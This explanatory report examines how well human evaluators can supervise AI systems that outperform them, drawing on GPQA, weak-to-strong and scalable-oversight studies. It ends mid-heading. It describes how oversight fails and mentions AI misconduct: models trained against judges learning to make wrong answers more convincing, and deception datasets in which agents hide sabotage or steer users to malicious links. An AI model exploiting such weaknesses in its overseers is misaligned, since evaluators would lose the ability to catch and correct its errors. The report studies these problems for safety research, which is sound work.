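# Whether human oversight of superhuman tasks amounts to near-chance supervision

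## What near-chance supervision is and how to measure it

Near-chance supervision means training an AI system on human judgments that are right only slightly more often than guesses. Developers steer today's AI models largely by having people judge the models' work, which depends on those people being able to tell good work from bad. They may not be able to when the work is far beyond their competence, and it is an open question how much information their judgments then carry.

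A language model is first trained to predict text. At that stage it continues a passage well but does not readily follow instructions. Nobody can write down a formula that scores an answer for helpfulness or honesty, but people can often recognise a helpful answer, so developers collect human judgments instead. In this report, a human evaluator is a person who labels an AI output right or wrong, or who picks the better of two outputs. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study, describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training reinforces behaviour that evaluators rate highly and penalises behaviour they rate poorly. Usually a second model learns to predict the ratings and then scores far more outputs than people could read, so the evaluators' good and bad habits affect all of those scores.

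Developers still train models on human judgments. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals", and the training data for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 includes material from users, human trainers and researchers. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys to do this work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and platforms such as Mercor place doctors and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models.

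### When the model outgrows the judge

Hiring experts helps only as long as some expert can follow the work. Burns and colleagues imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No evaluator could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives a more modest example, in which human judges cannot tell from reading a model's code whether it will run. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

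A superhuman task, here, is one that an AI system does better than any available human evaluator. Researchers have mostly studied tasks that are only beyond the particular people in the experiment, because scoring a judge requires knowing the right answer, and on a truly superhuman task there may be no one who knows it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explicitly recommends this substitute, using tasks that a specialist can supervise easily and a non-specialist cannot, with the specialist providing the correct answers. A non-specialist is an evaluator without training in the field of the question, however skilled they may be in other fields.

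Weak-to-strong training is a proposal for training capable models when their supervisors are poor judges. A weak supervisor labels examples, and a stronger model, the student, trains on those labels in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor. Burns and colleagues argue that this can work because the student may already have most of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training. A model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether the code follows the instructions, so the labels only need to draw out that knowledge rather than teach it. In their experiments, small models stood in for the human supervisors. The students usually beat them and closed part of the gap between the supervisors' performance and what the students could have achieved with correct labels. The share of the gap closed is called the performance gap recovered. Jeon, Sobotka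 and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that the student often ends up worse than its supervisors when the test data differ from the training data.

For any of this to work, the labels have to be right at least slightly more often than chance. Random labels carry no information about which of its many abilities people want the student to use. It therefore matters how far above chance human judgments are, and measuring that takes some care.

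### Chance level and the guess-corrected score

The chance level of a task is the accuracy that random guessing achieves, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. Raw accuracies from tasks with different chance levels are not directly comparable. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand industrial machines, gives the example of a score of 0.5, which is no evidence of ability if guessing would score 0.5 but is some evidence if guessing would score 0.25.

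The usual remedy comes from school examinations. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace it to 1924 and count it among 21 scoring methods in the literature. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains the reasoning. Assume that a person either knows an answer or guesses blindly among all the options. With four options, blind guessing produces about three wrong answers for every lucky one, so the examiner deducts one point for every three wrong answers. In general the score is R − W/(C − 1), with R right answers, W wrong answers and C options per question. If the person answers every question, dividing by the number of questions turns this into

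guess-corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI models on Australian clinical policy, uses exactly this formula. An evaluator who is right 55% of the time with two options scores (0.55 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.10. One who is right 34% of the time with four options scores (0.34 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.12. The two are about equally good, though their accuracies lie 21 points apart.

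| Guess-corrected score | Accuracy with two options | Accuracy with four options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.10 | 55% | 32.5% |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 43.75% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A guess-corrected score of 0.10 means the evaluator knows a tenth of the answers only if people either know an answer or guess. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called that assumption "usually totally implausible". Someone who can rule out one of four options on every question, and guesses among the other three, gets 33% right and scores 0.11 without knowing any answer outright. Frary also points out that misinformation pushes a score below zero, since a person who firmly believes a wrong option does worse than a guesser. The guess-corrected score is best treated as a common scale for comparing results, and it does not show how the evaluator arrived at them.

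As a working definition, near-chance supervision means labels with a guess-corrected score of about 0.1 or less, such as 55% accuracy with two options. The cutoff is a convention with no theoretical basis, and a model's training does not change abruptly when the score crosses it.

If a question's two answers are equally likely beforehand, a label with 55% accuracy removes about 0.7% of the uncertainty, measured in bits, while a label with 75% accuracy removes about 19%. When the score is near zero, the information is roughly proportional to its square, so halving the score leaves about a quarter of the information. Small studies cannot distinguish a weak signal from none. A person who guesses on 100 two-option questions will get 55 or more right about 18% of the time, and an experimenter needs about 400 independent judgments to estimate accuracy to within five percentage points either way.

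### When most of the outputs are right

The guess-corrected score works well when the options are equally likely to be correct. It fails when an evaluator checks the work of an AI system that is usually right, as capable systems normally are.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. An evaluator who approves everything without reading it is correct 90% of the time. With a chance level of 50%, the formula gives this evaluator a guess-corrected score of 0.8, even though they have contributed nothing. A second evaluator reads the outputs and approves 855 of the right ones (95%) and 70 of the wrong ones (70%). This evaluator is correct on those 855 approvals and on the 30 wrong outputs they reject, for an accuracy of 88.5%, which is lower than that of the evaluator who read nothing.

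Discrimination, the share of right outputs that an evaluator approves minus the share of wrong outputs approved, avoids this problem. The evaluator who approves everything has a discrimination of 1.00 − 1.00 = 0, and the one who reads has 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. The measure does not depend on the mix of right and wrong outputs. Statisticians call it Youden's J, and Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for using it, or a rescaled version of it, to choose the judges that evaluate AI models. They describe two judges who looked for policy violations in a set where 8.3% of the items were violations. One judge had the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, but caught only 57% of the violations, while the other caught 76%. Subtracting each judge's false-alarm rate gives discriminations of 0.49 and 0.61, so choosing by accuracy would have picked the worse judge.

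On a balanced set, with as many right outputs as wrong ones, the two measures coincide. Accuracy is then the average of the share of right outputs approved and the share of wrong outputs rejected. Write a for the first share and b for the share of wrong outputs approved:

accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2

guess-corrected score = (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2 × accuracy − 1 = a − b

and a − b is the discrimination. The evaluator who approves 95% and 70% would be right 62.5% of the time on a balanced set, and the guess-corrected score would be 0.25 as well. This is what allows results from differently built experiments to share one scale, provided that the experimenters report both approval rates or use a balanced set.

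In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed reinforcement learning with an unreliable judge and found that the outcome depends on the sign of the judge's discrimination. The model improves if discrimination is above zero, though more slowly the noisier the judge, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is below zero. They found the same boundary when they trained a small language model to write Python programs using deliberately corrupted rewards. This implies that even a judge only slightly better than chance would be good enough, given enough training. But their analysis assumes that the judge has one fixed error rate for right answers and another for wrong ones, and human errors are seldom so evenly spread.

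Discrimination doesn't account for the fact that one kind of mistake may be more harmful than the other. The careful evaluator in the example above approves 925 outputs, including most of the wrong ones. Of those approved, 7.6% are wrong, compared with 10% before any checking. False approvals like these generally do more damage in training than false rejections, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of the field.

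### What an average near chance can hide

Evaluators whose average accuracy is close to 50% can be in very different states of mind. The table shows what happens on 100 two-option questions when a majority vote of a great many evaluators replaces a single evaluator, assuming they judge independently and all have the same chance of being right on a given question.

| Pattern of judgments | One evaluator | Majority of very many |
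|---|---|---|
| Pure guessing on every question | 50% | 50% |
| A faint lean, 55% right on every question | 55% | close to 100% |
| 10 questions known, 90 guessed | 55% | 55% |
| 50 questions at 90% right, 50 at 20% right | 55% | 50% |

Adding more evaluators does not help if they are all purely guessing. Majority voting works well when each evaluator is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on every question, because their random errors cancel out. If each is right 55% of the time, a vote of 101 evaluators is right about 84% of the time, and a vote of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time. If evaluators all know the same ten answers and guess the rest, voting does not raise average accuracy, but it shows which answers they know. They agree on those ten questions and split about evenly on the others, so a developer could keep the unanimous labels and discard the rest.

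In the bottom row, half the questions contain something that misleads most people, perhaps a fluent but false explanation, so evaluators make a systematic error, meaning one they tend to share. Adding evaluators makes the average worse, because the majority is reliably wrong on those fifty questions. Agreement also stops helping a developer sort good labels from bad, since people agree on the false answers almost as strongly as on the true ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, makes the same distinction, noting that a procedure consulting people can overcome noise in their answers by sampling enough, but has to find different questions to ask them if they are systematically wrong.

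There are good reasons to expect systematic errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can produce them when people verify the outputs of more capable models. Bowkis and colleagues define a class of research tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light waves travel through this medium despite the lack of evidence for it, so polling more of them would not have corrected the error.

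Training can also make the pattern worse. Training on human approval rewards a model for removing the mistakes people notice but not the ones they miss, so Bowkis and colleagues expect the surviving errors to concentrate where reviewers are least likely to catch them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes the same danger with AI judges, where a model trained against a judge that has no reference answer can learn to make incorrect answers more convincing without making them more accurate. An evaluator's score on ordinary outputs may therefore overstate its score on outputs from a model trained against that evaluator.

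An automatic checker's average accuracy can hide errors that cluster on particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines test suites that reward AI models for writing working programs. The suites separated right from wrong on average, and the models' performance stayed within the margin that the researchers had set in advance. Yet close to half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs, and these bugs clustered on predictable tasks.

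Li and Cai (2026) show this mathematically for weak supervisors in general in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. They construct two cases where the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student that learns from them ends up with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. The results differ because the student inherits the supervisors' largest error if it can represent that error, and filters it out otherwise. The result covers only simple linear learners, but it seems likely to carry over to language models trained on human labels, because a capable model has read many human misconceptions and can represent them.

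### Answering, checking and choosing

People in experiments on human judgment do one of three jobs. They answer a question by producing or selecting an answer, check whether a finished answer is right, or choose the better of two answers. Studies of expert-level science questions measure answering, studies in which people vet an AI system's answers, code or proofs measure checking, and studies of research forecasts and proposals mostly measure choosing. Developers who train models on human labels need people to check and choose. How well people answer is only indirect evidence of how well they do either, because a person who could never have produced an answer may still notice that it contradicts itself, and researchers dispute to what extent checking is generally easier than producing.

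The chance level also differs. For answering in free text it is near zero, the value *AusClinBench* assigns. For choosing between two answers it is 50%. Collot and colleagues note that such comparisons are balanced by construction, because one answer is always better, so plain accuracy works well. Checking needs a measure of discrimination, for the reasons given above.

A yes-or-no verdict also depends on how strict the evaluator is, much more than a comparison does. *Relating Approach-to-Target and Detection Tasks in Animal Psychoacoustics* explains that in animal hearing tests, a listener who reports whether a sound occurred needs an internal criterion for "yes", and the best criterion shifts with the sounds in the session. A listener who reports which side the sound came from can keep the same criterion throughout. The effect was subtle in the animals' data.

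The format could have a large effect on the score of a lenient human evaluator. The person in the earlier example, who approves 95% of right outputs and 70% of wrong ones, has a discrimination of 0.25. In the textbook model of such decisions, each output leaves an impression of quality. These impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones, and right outputs make the better impression on average. The two approval rates imply that the centres of the curves are about 1.1 standard deviations apart. Under this model, the same person would reach a discrimination of about 0.42 with the best approval threshold. If shown a right output and a wrong one side by side, they would pick the right one about 79% of the time, a guess-corrected score of 0.57. Real evaluators need not fit the model, and in practice both outputs of a pair may be wrong, in which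 case the label records only which error looks better. Still, a gap between 0.25 in a checking study and 0.57 in a choosing study could come entirely from the format, with no difference in what the evaluators know.

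## Non-specialists answering expert-level science questions

Skilled non-specialists scored 34% on GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), the best-known test of expert-level science, where guessing would score 25%. David Rein and colleagues released the test in 2023. Domain experts wrote its 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which people cannot easily answer by searching the web. The non-specialists had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on average. Specialists who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after allowing for errors they identified in retrospect. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures.

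These non-specialists held PhDs in other sciences, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents that uses the same questions. Their guess-corrected score is still only 0.12, just above the working cutoff for near-chance supervision. The specialists' score is 0.53, or 0.65 with the allowance for errors.

AI models have since overtaken both groups. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page run by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, now ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, or 0.95 after correcting for guessing. In September 2026, the firm dropped the test from its main index because the best models had saturated it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Vals AI has stopped running the test for the same reason, and the top score on its *GPQA Diamond* page is 95.45%.

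### Why the Diamond questions look harder than they are

These model scores come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. It includes only questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most of the non-specialists answered incorrectly. The human scores of 65% and 34% belong to the wider question set, although *USA* and Artificial Analysis both report them for Diamond. They cannot be right for Diamond, because the selection rule means that the specialists who checked its questions answered all of them correctly.

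Selecting questions that people got wrong lowers those people's measured accuracy, even if the questions are no harder than the rest. Suppose three non-specialists try every question in a large set, and each has a 34% chance of answering any given question correctly. If only the questions that at least two of them missed are kept, the same three people score 20% on those questions, which is below chance. Three new people would score 34% on them.

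Because real questions differ in difficulty, selecting those that non-specialists got wrong also removes many that non-specialists can work out. New non-specialists should therefore do worse on Diamond than on the wider set, though better than the people whose failures selected it. The filter probably also favours questions with a tempting wrong option, which leads many people to the same mistake. Requiring both specialists to be right partly offsets these effects, because it removes questions with a faulty answer key, on which competence does not help. Non-specialists' accuracy on Diamond probably understates what they could contribute on science questions not filtered this way.

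### New people on the same questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave GPQA Diamond questions to new people as part of a broader comparison between human and AI judgment. They took 1,886 questions from nine collections. Six of these are GPQA Diamond; Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions; QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension on long texts; the BIG-Bench reasoning puzzles; and two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Search. The other three, Hidden Agenda, SHADE-Arena and Web of Lies, contain transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving someone.

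The participants were 420 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform. They had experience evaluating AI models but were not selected for scientific expertise. They earned £15 an hour and answered 18 questions in 53 minutes on average, about three minutes each. Three to five people answered each question, and the analysis used at most three of their answers. For comparison, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most frequent answer. They set aside SimpleQA Verified, on which the model was almost perfect, and used 40% of the remaining questions to tune their methods. They report results on the other 952.

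The table shows accuracy on the science, exam and reading questions, with guess-corrected scores in brackets.

| Question set | Chance level | One person | Majority vote | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (88 questions) | 25% | 38.3% (0.18) | 44.3% (0.26) | 68.2% (0.58) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (88) | about 5% | 9.5% (about 0.05) | 12.5% (about 0.08) | 19.3% (about 0.15) |
| QuALITY, hard questions (180) | 25% | 51.5% (0.35) | 61.1% (0.48) | 80.6% (0.74) |

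Guessing would get an estimated 5% on the sample from Humanity's Last Exam. About 24% of the full exam's questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need a written answer that nobody is likely to guess. The estimate assumes that the sample has the same mix and that the multiple-choice questions have about five options. On this estimate, both the individual and the majority vote fall within near-chance supervision.

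Some correct answers on this exam may be marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. Models' scores have still risen quickly. In mid-2025 every reported score was below 30%, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, gives 46.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 without tools. That model is older than Claude Fable 5.2, so the current record is probably higher. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists the full exam as a legacy test and uses a subset called HLE-Diamond instead.

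The reading questions need no specialist knowledge, yet a single person got only about half of them right. The texts are full-length stories, which can't be read carefully in a few minutes. This result seems to measure effort more than competence, and the same may be true of some of the other scores.

Surprisingly, these participants did better on Diamond in three minutes than scientists with PhDs did on the wider set in half an hour. AI tools are a likely explanation. Xu and colleagues let participants use the web and AI tools, but told them not to rely exclusively on AI and disabled copying and pasting. They collected the data between November 2025 and February 2026, when a small model could already answer two-thirds of these questions, so some of the measured human accuracy may have come from AI. They also excluded questions with complicated formatting, leaving 146 of the 198 Diamond questions.

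Another problem is that the right answer on GPQA was always Option 1, because the researchers kept the order of the source file. To check for bias, they compared how often people chose Option 1 on GPQA (38.2%) and on other multiple-choice sets (20.9%). This comparison cannot separate bias from knowledge, since anyone who chose Option 1 on GPQA was also right. Participants saw only one or two GPQA questions each on average, so few could have noticed the pattern, but people who are stuck may still lean towards the first option. If people chose it 30% of the time when guessing, instead of 25%, the individual score would fall from 0.18 to 0.12, the same as the original non-specialists' score.

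### What the gain from voting implies

Voting raised accuracy by 6 points on GPQA and by almost 10 on the reading questions. The gain depends on how much people share their errors. Suppose everyone has a 38.3% chance of being right on every GPQA question, people err independently, and their wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong options. A vote of three people, with ties broken at random, would then be right 42.5% of the time. If instead everyone knows the answers to the same questions and guesses the rest, the vote stays at 38.3%. The actual votes were right 44.3% of the time. On the reading questions, the calculation for independent errors gives 60.3%, and the actual votes were right 61.1% of the time.

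We would expect these results if people's errors were mostly independent, but a vote of three is a weak test of that. Suppose people are right 60% of the time on half of the GPQA questions and only 17% of the time on the other half, where most of them choose the same wrong option. Three voters would still reach about 41%, and with 88 questions the margin of error is about ten points either way. Only a much larger panel would clearly distinguish this case from one with independent errors.

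The deception transcripts, where participants judged whether an AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious, show stronger signs of shared error. On Web of Lies, individual participants and the majority vote were both right 73.3% of the time, whereas independent errors would have raised the vote's accuracy to about 82%. The deceptive transcripts in this set came from conversations in which a dishonest assistant had already talked a user out of a correct answer or sharply reduced their confidence in it, so they seem likely to mislead other people too.

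On SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent may be pursuing a hidden harmful task, individual participants were right only 43.8% of the time and their majority vote 42.2%. About two-thirds of the transcripts were deceptive, so always answering "suspicious" would have been more accurate. The participants' exact discrimination can't be calculated from accuracy alone, but it was at most about 0.16, even if they never raised a false alarm.

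### Questions that only people got right

A weak evaluator can still help a stronger AI system if the evaluator is right on questions the system gets wrong. The human majority and GPT-5-mini both answered 390 of the 952 questions correctly. Only the model was right on 266, only the human majority was right on 85 (8.9%), and neither was right on the remaining 211. If a developer could somehow send exactly those 85 questions to people and the rest to the model, accuracy would rise from the model's 68.9% to 77.8%.

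People must have got some of the 85 questions that the model missed right by luck. On GPQA Diamond, the model missed 28 questions and people got 9 of them right, when guessing would have got about 7. This is very little evidence that they knew science that the model lacked. They did better on the reading questions, where they got 16 of the model's 35 misses right, when guessing would have got about 9. Deception transcripts were less than a fifth of the test but accounted for 28 of the 85 questions. In SHADE-Arena, people noticed behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, while the model caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. On FACTS Search, the questions that only people got right were simple lookups, and people could search the web while the model had to answer from memory.

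To find such questions in practice, Xu and colleagues used the confidence rating the model gave with each answer, which they adjusted using the questions they had set aside. They tried several rules for passing a question to people, such as doing so whenever the model's confidence was below a threshold. The best rules reached 69.3%, about four questions better than the model alone, but the study was much too small to distinguish this from no gain.

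The method failed because the model was fairly confident on the questions where it needed help. Its mean confidence was 0.65 on questions that only people got right, 0.77 on those that only the model got right, and 0.81 on those that both got right. It was lowest, at 0.52, on questions that neither got right. A low threshold therefore mostly sends people questions that they cannot answer either, and a higher one sends them questions that the model would have got right. The rule the researchers examined in detail sent people only 9 of the 85 questions. Xu and colleagues calculated that even a threshold chosen using the correct answers would have reached only 69.5%. On the deception transcripts, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

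### Showing people the AI's two likeliest answers

The researchers also tried helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. Before answering each question, 46 new participants saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy on 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

| Questions | One person, unaided | One person, shown two answers |
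|---|---|---|
| Model right (46) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model wrong (76) | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All (122) | 28.4% | 38.3% |

About two-thirds of the overall gain came from questions that the model had already answered correctly. The 5-point gain on the remaining questions was not statistically significant. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. If adopting a suggestion counts as approving it, their discrimination was 0.16. This figure is rough because participants saw two suggestions, and the second was sometimes correct when the first was not.

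This matters for oversight because the model can already supply correct answers, so a supervisor contributes by rejecting wrong ones. People who rejected an incorrect suggestion were right 28.9% of the time, compared with 22.0% for those who adopted one. Participants also tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second. They did best when a suggestion made checking easier, for example by pointing to the relevant part of a long story. On tedious questions, some people seemed to accept a wrong suggestion instead of doing the careful work they would otherwise have done. People may also defer to an AI in conversation, but these participants deferred after reading just two short explanations.

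In another method, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, passed those it was unsure of to people, and combined the results. This worked for some factual questions, but on GPQA it got one of 12 questions right, whereas the majority answer from unaided people was right on six. Most of these questions required several pieces of expert knowledge at once. Sometimes the model answered every part confidently, asked people nothing, and was still wrong. On the deception transcripts, the method got every question wrong. In one transcript, the assistant tried to get a user to click a malicious link, but the model split the conversation into ten questions about gardening and never asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

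### Ruling out a wrong answer

All of these experiments asked people to give the right answer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) observe that a person who cannot give the right answer may still recognise a wrong one. For example, a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem is not cardiovascular. They call such a judgment a complementary label and show how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from many of these labels without knowing any right answers.

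Suppose every question has K options. For each question, the developer picks one option at random and asks a specialist in that area whether it is correct. The developer gets an ordinary label if the specialist says yes and a complementary label if the specialist says no. Every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out by a complementary label.

Let A be the AI system's accuracy and q the share of complementary labels that its answers avoid. When the system is right, it always avoids the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, so it avoids the ruled-out one with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). This gives

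q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1)

and solving for A gives the estimator

estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Suppose specialists rule out one option on each of 300 four-option questions, and the AI system has chosen the ruled-out option on 40 of them. It has avoided that option on the other 260, so q is 260/300, or 0.867, and its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.867 − 2 = 0.60. The labels exposed errors on 13.3% of the questions. Each label had a one-in-three chance of exposing a wrong answer, so the system must have been wrong on about three times as many questions, or 40%.

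Complementary labels give a noisier estimate, with a standard error in this example of 5.9 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for 300 ordinary labels. Matching that precision takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many complementary labels, which here means 1,300 instead of 300. This multiple rises with the number of options and is highest for inaccurate systems.

Yin and colleagues tested the estimator on GPQA with GPT-5-nano, another small OpenAI model. With 120 complementary labels per run, the average estimate over three runs was 59.2%, close to the 59.5% that the full answer key gave. The match was partly luck, because the typical standard error of a single run was 9.4 points. They also used complementary labels to guide two programs that automatically search for better ways to combine calls to a language model. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on GPQA, mathematics questions and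 classifying medical abstracts. For each program, though, the researchers tried both the raw share q and the corrected estimate as the guiding score and reported whichever worked better.

This approach suggests another reading of the 34% that non-specialists scored on GPQA. Someone who could only rule out one wrong option per question, and guessed among the other three, would score about 33%. If all four options are equally likely beforehand, this person's guess gives about 0.025 bits of information about the right answer, while naming the wrong option gives 0.415 bits, more than sixteen times as much. A supervisor who is close to chance at choosing answers could therefore be considerably more useful at rejecting them.

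It is unknown whether GPQA's non-specialists could reliably reject wrong options. Yin and colleagues generated their labels from answer keys, so every rejection in their experiments was correct. The four options of a GPQA question also tend to belong to one field, which makes it hard to assign each to a different specialist. Open-ended work may have no fixed options. The method requires evaluators who know which options they can safely reject. Researchers have also studied this kind of self-knowledge in forecasts of experiments.

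Mistaken rejections distort the accuracy estimate a lot. In the example above, if people reject the right answer one time in ten, the estimate drops from 60% to 46%. If they choose which option to reject at random, the estimate averages 25%, however accurate the AI system is.

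## Non-specialists checking an AI's answer

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic ran an early test of scalable oversight in which people could question an unreliable AI model. Participants answered hard questions better than the model did and better than they did on their own, which suggested that people could get sound answers from a system they had no reason to trust. When Recchia and colleagues later chose questions that participants could barely answer alone, participants' advantage over the model disappeared.

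The Anthropic participants answered four-option questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, and from QuALITY, the reading test. For QuALITY, they had five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants could ask the model anything and could restart the conversation to see whether it gave the same answer again. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it. The table shows accuracy, with guess-corrected scores in brackets.

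| | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% (0.43) | 48.6% (0.31) |
| Four people alone, voting | 66.0% (0.55) | 50.0% (0.33) |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% (0.54) | 66.9% (0.56) |
| One person with the model | 75.4% (0.67) | 76.8% (0.69) |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% (0.71) | 86.0% (0.81) |

These figures come from only eight people. The researchers hired five for each task and excluded the one who scored highest without help (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY), because the experiment was meant for people who knew less than the model. They also revealed the right answer after each question, which nobody could do on a superhuman task, though participants hardly improved with practice. Even when the four voters reported the highest possible confidence, they were wrong on 19% of the MMLU questions.

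### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. Participants did best when they asked the model nothing. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others.

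A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. If people either know an answer or guess, an unaided accuracy of 57.2% means that they know 42.9% of the answers. Suppose they accept the model's answer on the remaining 57.1%, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, which was its overall accuracy when asked directly. Their accuracy would then be

0.429 + 0.571 × 0.572 = 0.756

or 75.6%, almost exactly the 75.4% that participants achieved. The match is partly luck, since the model probably does better on questions that people also find easy. Still, people could have gained 18 points this way without detecting a single flaw in anything the model told them.

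The message counts are weak evidence by themselves, because people ask more about questions they find hard and would get more of those wrong even if asking helped. The votes offer some further support. On MMLU, voting added 9 points when people worked alone but less than 3 when they had the model, as we would expect if they had all adopted the model's mistakes.

On QuALITY, by contrast, voting added only 1 point without the model and 9 points with it. Participants used the model to find passages in the story, either by asking it for a quotation that contained the answer or by searching the text for a name it had mentioned, and then read the passages themselves. Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between the number of messages and accuracy on this task.

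Deferring to the model beats the model alone only because people know some answers that it doesn't, and there are fewer of those answers when the model is better. But looking up a passage can still work with a better model, as long as the passage exists and the person understands it.

### Questions that participants could barely answer alone

Recchia and colleagues designed their first experiment so that prior knowledge would be of little use. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each person four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants discussed each question with GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes. They knew it was usually but not always right, and the instructions taught them the questioning tactics that Anthropic's participants had recommended. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of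 each person's four questions correctly when the researchers tested it beforehand.

Before the conversation, participants were right 55% of the time, a guess-corrected score of 0.10, which is exactly the cutoff for near-chance supervision. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time. This was a large improvement but still significantly below the model's own 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all of its original answers.

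The model had been wrong on 192 of the questions, and participants got 72 of these right (37.5%), which means they approved 62.5% of its wrong answers. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies that they approved about 82% of its right answers, a discrimination of about 0.20.

Most of the rise in accuracy therefore came from adopting the opinion of a model that was usually right. If participants' unaided accuracy was 55% both on questions the model got right and on questions it got wrong, their first answers agreed with the model's 55% of the time when it was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong, which is a discrimination of 0.10 before the conversation. The conversation added about another 0.10.

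Some of this discrimination may not have been the participants' doing either. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which the participant ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20, GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participant may simply have followed it. Excluding these 20 lowers the discrimination to about 0.12. In another 40, participants noticed that the model contradicted itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. The remaining 12 included typing errors and lucky guesses. Catching contradictions is a real skill, but it would not help much against a model that is consistently mistaken or lies well.

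Participants' rejections were more useful for filtering out wrong answers than for correcting them. About 41% of the answers they rejected were wrong, compared with 25% of all the model's answers, so switching to the other option was a mistake more often than not. Discarding the rejected answers instead would have raised the accuracy of the remaining set from 75% to 80%.

Before the conversation began, half of the participants also read an argument by GPT-3.5 for each of the two answers. The arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy, which ended at 73% with them and 69% without. But participants who read them moved less towards the model's answer and were significantly more accurate on the questions it had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. If both groups were right on 82% of the questions that the model got right, their totals imply a discrimination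 of about 0.28 with the arguments and 0.12 without them. Reading an argument for the other answer may have helped people notice errors, even though the same model wrote both arguments.

### Twenty minutes of online research

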